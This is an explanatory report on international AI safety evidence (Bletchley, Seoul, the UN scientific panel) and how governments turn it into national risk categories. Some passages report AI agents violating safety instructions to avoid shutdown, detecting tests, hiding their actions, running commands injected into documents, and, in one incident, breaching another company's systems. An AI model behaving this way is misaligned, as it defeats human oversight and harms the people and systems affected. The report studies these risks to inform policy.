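# Shared international evidence on AI safety and national classification of AI risks

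## What countries agreed at Bletchley: common evidence, separate categories

The Bletchley Declaration is an international political statement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It has no enforcement mechanism. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit that the British government convened at Bletchley Park in England. The countries included China, India, the United States, France, Germany and four other EU member states. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

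In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments set out to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks of the most advanced AI. They also accepted that a country's approach to regulation could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A risk classification officially sorts AI systems, uses or models into categories that carry different legal duties. Two governments could rely on the same studies, yet one might require a licence for a kind of system that the other leaves unregulated.

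### The wording of the two commitments

The classification clause is in a paragraph about AI regulation in general, which opens by stating that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and so best addressed through cooperation. The governments then agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and added that this "could include making, where appropriate," the classifications just quoted. This wording is permissive, so a country can act consistently with it by classifying nothing or by using any number of tiers. Classification appears as one way to keep regulation proportionate, so that a spelling checker does not face the same requirements as a system that screens welfare claims.

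States could already classify AI systems under their own laws, so the clause only confirms an existing freedom. It sets no conditions, and no government has to explain its categories to the others or recognise theirs.

The Declaration deals with frontier AI separately. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models (models that can do, or be adapted to do, many different tasks) whose abilities "match or exceed" those of "today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that have harmful capabilities at that level. A language model that writes software and plans laboratory experiments could be an example of the general kind, and a specialised program for designing toxic molecules an example of the narrow kind. "Today" is better read as moving with time than as fixed at November 2023, because many ordinary products would now meet the 2023 standard. On this reading,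 frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with narrow systems of comparably dangerous ability.

The governments adopted a two-part agenda for frontier AI. The first part is to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", build a shared scientific understanding of them, and maintain that understanding as capabilities grow. The second is to build "respective risk-based policies", with governments "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". Here again, approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks.

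This second passage matters more for frontier AI than the classification clause does. The words "may differ" make it hard to argue that countries owed each other a common line on the most dangerous models. The classification clause alone would leave room for that argument, since it could be read as covering only everyday uses of AI. But the policies have a stated purpose, "to ensure safety in light of such risks". A government that accepted the shared findings but did nothing about them would struggle to defend its inaction by citing the Declaration, even though nobody could compel it to act.

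"Applicable legal frameworks" can include EU law as well as national law. The signatories noted that their references to "countries" include international organisations acting within their competences. The EU is one such organisation, and its AI Act sets risk categories for both France and Ireland.

### Hazard, risk and the step to a category

Distinguishing between "hazard", "risk" and "threat" helps to show where two governments with the same evidence can disagree. Writers on AI often use these terms interchangeably, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), although the terms have different meanings in the fields they come from.

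A hazard is something able to cause harm, such as an AI model's ability to find flaws in hospital software and write the code to exploit them. Exposure is how far people or systems in a given country come into contact with the hazard. In this example, it is the number of hospitals that an attacker using the model could reach online. Vulnerability is how badly those hospitals would be hurt, given their defences and institutions. A hospital with outdated software and no backup paper records is highly vulnerable. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm when the hazard combines with exposure and vulnerability.

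The same scientific finding about the model can mean different levels of risk in different countries. In a hypothetical example, country A has 1,000 hospitals that attackers can reach online, and 5% of them run the flawed software. Country B has 100 such hospitals, and 60% of them run it. An attacker has 50 easy targets in A and 60 in B, even though B has only a tenth as many reachable hospitals. If hospitals in A can send patients to neighbouring hospitals and those in B cannot, the risk in B is higher still.

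Official definitions of risk also vary. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, wording very close to that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety guide that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international standards. ISO 31073, a risk management vocabulary standard, defines risk more broadly, to include good effects as well as bad. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out that the ISO definition relates to an organisation's objectives, while the Act's relates to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company using ISO 31073 and a regulator using the Act could therefore assess different things in their "risk assessments" of the same product.

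Classification attaches legal duties to a risk estimate. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of law enforcement, where facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence by AI each need to be examined separately for the rights they may infringe. A government might ban one of these uses, require an impact assessment for another, and leave the third to the courts.

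Where it draws those lines depends partly on its risk tolerance, the level of risk it is willing to accept before it acts. Two governments might agree that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack closing a major hospital for a week. One accepts that risk to keep the model widely available, while the other orders the developer to restrict it. More research would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts. The difference between countries A and B, by contrast, is factual, and anyone with a good survey of hospital software could check it. A government can cite "national circumstances" in either situation without disclosing whether it means local facts or its own preferences.

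### Seoul, the United Nations and New Delhi

Governments returned to both commitments at the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. All three texts appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders intended to use common scientific assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This went a little further than Bletchley, where governments had mentioned collaborating on policy but not aligning it.

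None of the Seoul texts contains the phrase "national circumstances", and the closest equivalents are scattered and weaker. Ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks for frontier risks "in our respective jurisdictions" and acknowledged "our different domestic capacities", while the leaders wrote of AI innovation "in line with our governance frameworks". Capacity is a narrower idea than circumstances. A government that lacks expert evaluators has a reason to ask for help, but that alone is no reason to want a different legal category. The leaders also stressed interoperability, which is only needed if countries have different rules. It means making those rules work together, for instance by having regulators accept each other's test results.

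At Seoul, ministers added a plan to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a system's ability or propensity to evade human oversight, for example through deception or by copying itself without human approval.

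With a common threshold, governments would agree on when a risk counts as severe, but each would still decide what a developer must do when a model reaches that point. Even this partial agreement is harder than it looks, because the criteria that the Seoul ministers suggested for judging risk include a model's "deployment contexts" and "reach", which vary by country, as well as its capabilities, which are much the same wherever it runs. A threshold based on capabilities alone could apply everywhere, but if it also included deployment and reach, the same model might cross it in South Korea but not in Kenya.

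At the United Nations, governments separated evidence from policy by giving them to different bodies. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to the Pact for the Future, the General Assembly decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set out how both would work. The panel is to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it informs decisions without recommending any. The Dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss the "interoperability and compatibility" of their approaches, among many other topics. The resolution contains no clause on national risk categories, but neither body has any power to classify risks anyway. Both are also limited to non-military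 AI. When the panel's first report came out in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that what to do with the science was "now up to all of us", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 put more weight on national freedom. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is the draft that reached EU delegations a few days before the summit. In it, participants promised to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty" and took note of largely voluntary initiatives. The draft contains no threshold for severe risk. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the declaration.

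### Why such different governments could sign

The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is the best documentary evidence for the thinking behind the Bletchley wording. It records "many participants" affirming that interoperable approaches do not require "complete uniformity of domestic approaches", because countries may need targeted measures based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks, a phrase also used in the Declaration. Participants also held "a range of views" on which risks should come first. The summary is the host's account and attributes neither view to a particular country, but it shows that acceptance of differing rules was a stated position at the summit.

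Less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which supports testing based on AI risk levels and "tiered and category-based management". It also calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" and objects to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. At the summit, Reuters reported, the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui insisted that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

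In a speech in London on the day of the Declaration, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for "a common set of understandings among nations" and said that the United States intended its domestic policies as a model for global policy (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She also wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from AI-designed bioweapons to a faulty algorithm that causes a pensioner to lose his health insurance.

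India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, warned the summit against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, as had happened with social media. He added that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape the rules, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). There is less evidence of what EU members thought. In the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a spokesperson for the French Presidency welcomed joint work to "analyse, understand and respond to" the risks of certain frontier models. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time.

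This evidence does not show why any government accepted the classification clause, but it is reasonable to infer that the clause made signing easier. China could keep its tiered management, the EU could finish its Act, the United States could continue with executive action and voluntary company commitments, and India could avoid endorsing a scheme that someone else had designed. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* supports the inference about China, interpreting Beijing's initiative as an effort to protect its access to AI and its sovereignty. The clause may also have mattered little, because a text with no binding duties is easy to sign.

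Later summits offer weak evidence that governments sign more readily when they keep control of the categories. China attended the ministerial meeting in Seoul, where the subject was common thresholds, but did not join the agreements, as MLex (2024) noted. It then joined the New Delhi declaration, which included language on sovereignty and voluntary measures. However, India and the United States both signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which included thresholds, and China may have had other objections, since the companion declaration by leaders called for promoting "democratic values".

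In November 2023 governments could put off the question of whether, in practice, countries could share the facts while each decided what those facts meant in law, because the common evidence did not yet exist. That evidence is now available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition of the assessment commissioned at Bletchley, sets out the science without specific policy recommendations, and each government is responsible for deciding what to do with it.

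## How the shared evidence is produced

Governments can draw on two international assessments of the science of AI risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of one, the *International AI Safety Report*, in February 2026. The other comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July 2026. Both groups review existing research, judge how strong it is, and report what it supports, but they don't run their own experiments.

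### Who asks for the evidence and who writes it

The governments at Bletchley asked for the safety report, but no treaty or resolution established it. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, still share the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities and research organisations. More than 100 experts contributed in all.

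Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the EU, nominated its members. The United States is not on the published list of nominators, although researchers at American universities hold many of the writing and advisory posts.

The UN panel has a more formal basis. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 experts through an open call, for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The 40 members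 come from 37 countries. The Assembly wanted one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The General Assembly approved the 40 names in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although two American scientists serve on the panel. It argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This is unconvincing as a description of the panel's powers, since the panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend that others do. The objection makes more sense as a worry that shared evidence will lead to international rules. Euronews (2026) reported that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, described the appointments as a step towards "global scientific understanding of AI". When he presented the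 panel's findings in July, he told governments "do not wait", according to the UN transcript. A government that opposes international rules on AI could reasonably see the science as the first stage of a campaign for them.

### What the authors may assess

The safety report deals with general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition covers only eight "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Four involve malicious use: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, which are unreliable behaviour and loss of human control. The other two, classed in the report as systemic, are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and his co-authors dropped these partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

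The UN panel can study the opportunities and risks of any kind of AI. Its seven working groups cover subjects from the science of AI to farming, labour markets, human rights and child safety. The one firm limit is military use, which the General Assembly excluded. The panel applies this exclusion to autonomous weapons and to chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military. It can therefore study whether a model would help a terrorist group to make a pathogen, but not whether the same model would help an army, even though the model's ability is identical in both cases. A government that wants to classify the model by all its possible uses will have to find evidence on the military ones elsewhere.

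Both groups accept that the same technology can have different effects in different places. Bengio and colleagues note that risks may show up differently across countries. One reason may be that countries differ in exposure, in the sense used earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

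The UN panel's examples have more to do with vulnerability. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed for other markets may not work against a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Benefits vary too. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the screening saved patients' sight because a care network was already there to treat them.

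The panel's most striking comparison, between the United States and Denmark, is less secure. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that institutions matter. They may well matter, but the studies covered different workers and used different methods, which could also explain the contrast.

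### Review and the last word

The safety report goes through two rounds of review. Specialists in each subject read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the report assesses. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

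No government can therefore block a finding, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. But this also means that no government has accepted the findings. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China or India could nominate an adviser and later reject a conclusion without contradicting itself.

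The UN panel worked much faster. It first met in March 2026, met for three days in Madrid in April, held more than 60 online meetings, and finished in time for a July launch. Each working group drafted its own part, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group of volunteers handled urgent editing.

Bengio described the final step to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Each member read the whole text and decided whether to sign off, and none refused. Any member who had refused could have had the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not have stopped publication.

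The panel mentions no outside review in its account of this process and leaves wider consultation with external experts for later. This is a weakness compared with the safety report, though understandable given the timetable. UN staff have little formal influence over the content. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, but the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

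The two assessments have separate mandates, but they also share people and source material. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to the safety report. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the safety report's synthesis of AI risks. When both publications reach the same conclusion about, say, loss of control, a government should not count that as two independent confirmations.

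### What the UN panel found

The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. Ressa said at the launch that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government can assume that most of a very mixed group could support a finding in the report, but it should not treat the absence of a finding as a sign of safety.

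The UN panel gives most prominence to the speed of AI progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These figures run only to May 2026.

Methods for checking the models have not kept pace. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may detect when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In the laboratory, some agents have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. When attackers hid commands in documents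 and code, widely used AI coding agents ran them in up to 84% of attempts.

Control over AI is highly concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot inspect.

Other findings concern harm that is already happening. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. It also links chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

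The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- the shape of AI's effects on labour markets
- how far AI increases the risk of chemical or biological attacks by non-state actors
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its full life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
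- how well existing governance instruments work in practice
- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, autonomy and society

Two of these gaps directly affect classification. At Seoul, ministers named help with chemical and biological weapons as a capability that could pose severe risks. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The second gap is the thin evidence on governance instruments. A government choosing between a licence and a voluntary code cannot learn from the panel which one works better.

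Research on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings, which also makes it harder for other countries to rely on "national circumstances". A government in Dhaka or Kampala may be right that a system is more dangerous there than in London, but it is less likely to have a study that shows this.

Some governments hoped for more direct help. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio replied that making recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Ressa later argued that this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

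In practice, the line between evidence and advice is blurry. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who controls an AI agent. A minister could fairly read both statements as advice, but they are so general that governments still have to decide which systems belong in which category.

### The evidence dilemma

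Both papers describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to decide well, but may lose the chance to prevent harm if they wait for conclusive findings. According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The delay arises because scientists have to design a study, collect data, write a paper and get it published, which can take months or years, while companies keep releasing products. The UN panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a study of some harm took a year from start to publication, the newest systems on its publication date could handle tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems it tested could. The study might still be right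 about the older systems, but a regulator would have to guess how far it applied to the new ones.

Bengio suggested to the General Assembly that governments should let the stakes guide them when they are unsure about a risk. Suppose a government is considering a program that marks school essays and may be unfair to some pupils, and a model that may help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It can allow the essay-marking program, study it for a year, and have teachers re-mark the essays if it turns out to be biased. Nobody can undo an epidemic, so the case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger for the second product. Several AI companies made this kind of choice in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

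Stakes alone do not settle the matter, since governments with different risk tolerances would still disagree about how much evidence justifies a ban.

The UN panel may issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, which can shorten the delay. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found three conditions for loss of control present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

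The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

A brief published within months of an incident is far more useful to a regulator than a chapter the following year, but it is also easier to get wrong. The panel published this brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Governments would be wise to treat a brief as grounds for temporary precautions and wait for fuller review before basing permanent categories on its conclusions.

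### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden challenged the panel's claim to independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that outsiders have no way to check that claim. They stated that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

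The panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. The panel does not publish the amounts or conditions of their donations, or its members' declarations of interest. The General Assembly required candidates to disclose their interests but did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

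Ressa had told the Assembly in June that disclosure was continuous and that the panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents. These safeguards are sensible, but the public has to take them on trust. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and have much of the expertise, which is a good argument for including such people and also for publishing their interests.

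The issue came up again in September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. The brief criticised OpenAI, so these ties alone do not show bias in the company's favour, but they make it harder to defend keeping the declarations private.

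The Umeå researchers also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, although the panel describes its mandate as including the documentation of disagreements. Ressa's remark about building towards the centre largely supports their objection. She also said that members could register dissent during drafting and that it stayed visible, but the published report records only a broad consensus. The right to refuse sign-off is less useful to a member who thinks one section is too mild than to one who rejects the whole report. Regulators reading the report cannot tell a finding that all 40 members firmly support from one that 25 support and 15 only tolerate, though the first is a better basis for a legal duty. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views and state how confident it is in each.

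Their third criticism is that the panel relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers assess their own products. Some of this is unavoidable, because companies control access to the most capable models and the panel has no power to demand access. But the panel could mark which findings depend on a developer's own tests, which a government would want to know when deciding whether to require independent testing.

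The researchers argue less convincingly that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems. Only three of the eight headings in its main survey of the evidence concern frontier models or agents, while others deal with language, inequality, public information and human rights. But the researchers are right that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

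Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio expects policies based on the report to repeat this omission. The risk seems modest, because lawmakers can name the responsible developer or user in their own statutes, and because the panel, in one passage Salvaggio quotes, identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

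The Umeå researchers asked whether states could filter the panel's findings. This is partly answered in the September press release, which describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". According to Oweke, developing countries sought a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any route for government influence. The final resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. The risk of keeping governments out is that they may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

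They also keep some leverage over the panel. It depends on voluntary contributions, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). At its eighty-second session, which opens that September, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

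## From a scientific finding to a legal category

To turn the findings of the *International AI Safety Report* or the UN panel into a legal category, a government has to add facts about its own country, decide how much risk it will accept, and find a law that lets it act. The table divides this work into six steps.

| Step | What the government has to establish | How countries can differ |
|---|---|---|
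| Hazard | What the model can do, and how good the evidence is | In fact, but only slightly, because the model is the same everywhere |
| Exposure | How often people or systems in the country come into contact with the hazard | In fact |
| Vulnerability | How badly the hazard would hurt them | Mostly in fact, but putting a price on lost care or lost lives is a value judgement |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk is acceptable, and how certain the government needs to be | In values |
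| Legal power | Which laws allow it to act, and against whom | In law |
| Duty | What a developer or user must do | In values, within legal limits |

### A worked example

Suppose that a new AI model raises the success rate of cyberattacks on hospitals from 10% to 12%. All the figures here are invented. Attackers make 200 attempts a year on hospitals in country A, so it can expect 4 more successful attacks a year. Each one costs $5 million, so the extra expected harm is $20 million a year. Country B faces 50 attempts a year at $1 million per success, so it can expect 1 more successful attack and $1 million of extra harm.

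If both governments classify a model as high-risk when it adds more than $10 million of expected harm a year, only A will classify this model as high-risk. The two governments agree about the model and have the same risk tolerance, so the difference comes entirely from facts about attackers and hospitals.

Suppose B sets its threshold at $0.5 million instead. Both countries then classify the model as high-risk, although nobody has learned anything new about it and only B's risk tolerance has changed. B may have a good reason for the lower figure, since $1 million could be a large part of a small country's hospital budget.

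The law may still prevent B from regulating the model. If its health ministry has power over hospitals but not over AI developers, the ministry cannot require a licence for the model, but it can order hospitals to keep offline backups. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé favour measures of this kind in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI website. When governments cannot reliably predict how likely or severe a harm is, they can still reduce vulnerability and limit how far the harm spreads.

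Such measures can also change a model's category. If backups reduce the damage from a successful attack in A from $5 million to $2 million, the extra expected harm falls to $8 million, and the model drops below A's threshold.

In the last step, each country attaches legal consequences to the category. "High-risk" might mean registration in one country and a ban in another, so two countries that use the same label can treat a product more differently than two that use different labels.

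### Uncertainty and method

Real tests seldom produce a single reliable number. Suppose the estimate for the model ranges from 0.5 to 5 percentage points, with 2 as the best guess. A's extra harm then ranges from $5 million to $50 million, which includes its $10 million threshold. If A uses the best guess or the top of the range, it will classify the model as high-risk. If it wants to be confident that the harm exceeds the threshold before imposing duties, it will use the bottom of the range and won't classify the model as high-risk.

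B's harm ranges from $0.25 million to $2.5 million. If B's threshold is $10 million, it can ignore the uncertainty, because even the highest estimate is well below that. If its threshold is $0.5 million, it has the same problem as A. Both governments would then want to know whether the model adds more than 1 percentage point, the figure at which each reaches its threshold. One good study could answer that question for both, despite their different circumstances.

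The calculation also assumes that the model does not affect the number of attacks. If it makes attacks cheap enough to double the attempts in A to 400, successes rise from 20 a year (10% of 200) to 48 (12% of 400). The extra harm is then $140 million, seven times the original figure. A laboratory test of the model's hacking ability would reveal little about the number of attacks, which depends on how criminals respond. The 2-point increase may not apply everywhere either, since a model tested against well-defended networks could be more useful to attackers in a country with older software.

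Specialists have no agreed way to handle these problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an established method for cyber risk that, like the example, combines the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of targets and the size of losses. Its designers had human attackers in mind, and it cannot model AI systems that attack on their own or improve quickly. Methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

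Laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for assessments of large-scale AI risks but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, mostly leave the method undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. Two regulators with the same data, circumstances and risk tolerance could therefore put the same risk in different categories because they used different risk models. Attributing that difference to national circumstances would be misleading.

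### Whether scientists can leave values to governments

The rule that the UN panel must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive relies on something like a division of labor in which scientists supply the facts and governments supply the values. The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this division in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

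Researchers who suspect that a model can help attackers break into hospitals must make the same judgement before they announce their suspicion, so they face a version of the evidence dilemma before any government does.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician inoculating a child needs more certainty that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, and using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for the vet. The scientist should instead give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide according to what is at stake.

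Jeffrey's argument is a good defence of sharing evidence but classifying risks separately. Suppose scientists report a 50% chance that the model adds 5 points to the success rate of attacks and a 50% chance that it adds 0.5. The extra expected harm is $27.5 million in A and about $1.4 million in B. If a licensing scheme would prevent all of this harm but cost A $20 million a year and B $2 million, then A should adopt it and B should not, even though neither has any reason to dispute the scientists' probabilities.

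Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 50% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50%, and so has still judged some evidence good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal. He also conceded that actual science looks quite different from his account, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

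Heather Douglas found value judgements even earlier in the process, when scientists record their data. In *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000), she argued that scientists need to consider ethical and social values wherever their errors could have consequences outside science. One of her examples, which she also used in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study of the toxic chemical dioxin. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, kept a fourth as a control, and examined slides of their livers after two years. Over the next 14 years, three groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

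A pathologist has to classify a growth even when the slide is unclear. Calling it cancerous may lead to needless regulation, while calling it harmless may leave people unprotected. In the case of dioxin, an industry-sponsored re-examination made the chemical look less dangerous and contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose the model in the worked example gets into a test network but fails to lock any files. The evaluators might find that the model adds 5 points if they count this as a successful attack, but only 0.5 if they do not. The whole range could come from this one decision, made before anyone calculates a probability.

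Advisers make value judgements too. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner but concludes that, for practical reasons, science advisers cannot avoid them. The UN panel made one when it set a higher standard of evidence for contested findings. A government that fears missed dangers more than false alarms might have preferred a lower standard.

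Jeffrey is right about the final decision, because no international panel could choose a single cut-off that suits both A and B. But Douglas's evidence shows that governments do not receive pure facts to which they can apply their own values. Scientists can reduce the problem by publishing results under several definitions of success and explaining their choices. Douglas expects this openness to make it easier to see why scientists disagree. It would also let a government with unusual priorities rework the figures.

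### How far specialists agree on severity

Value judgements within the science would matter less if specialists largely agreed on how severe each risk is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

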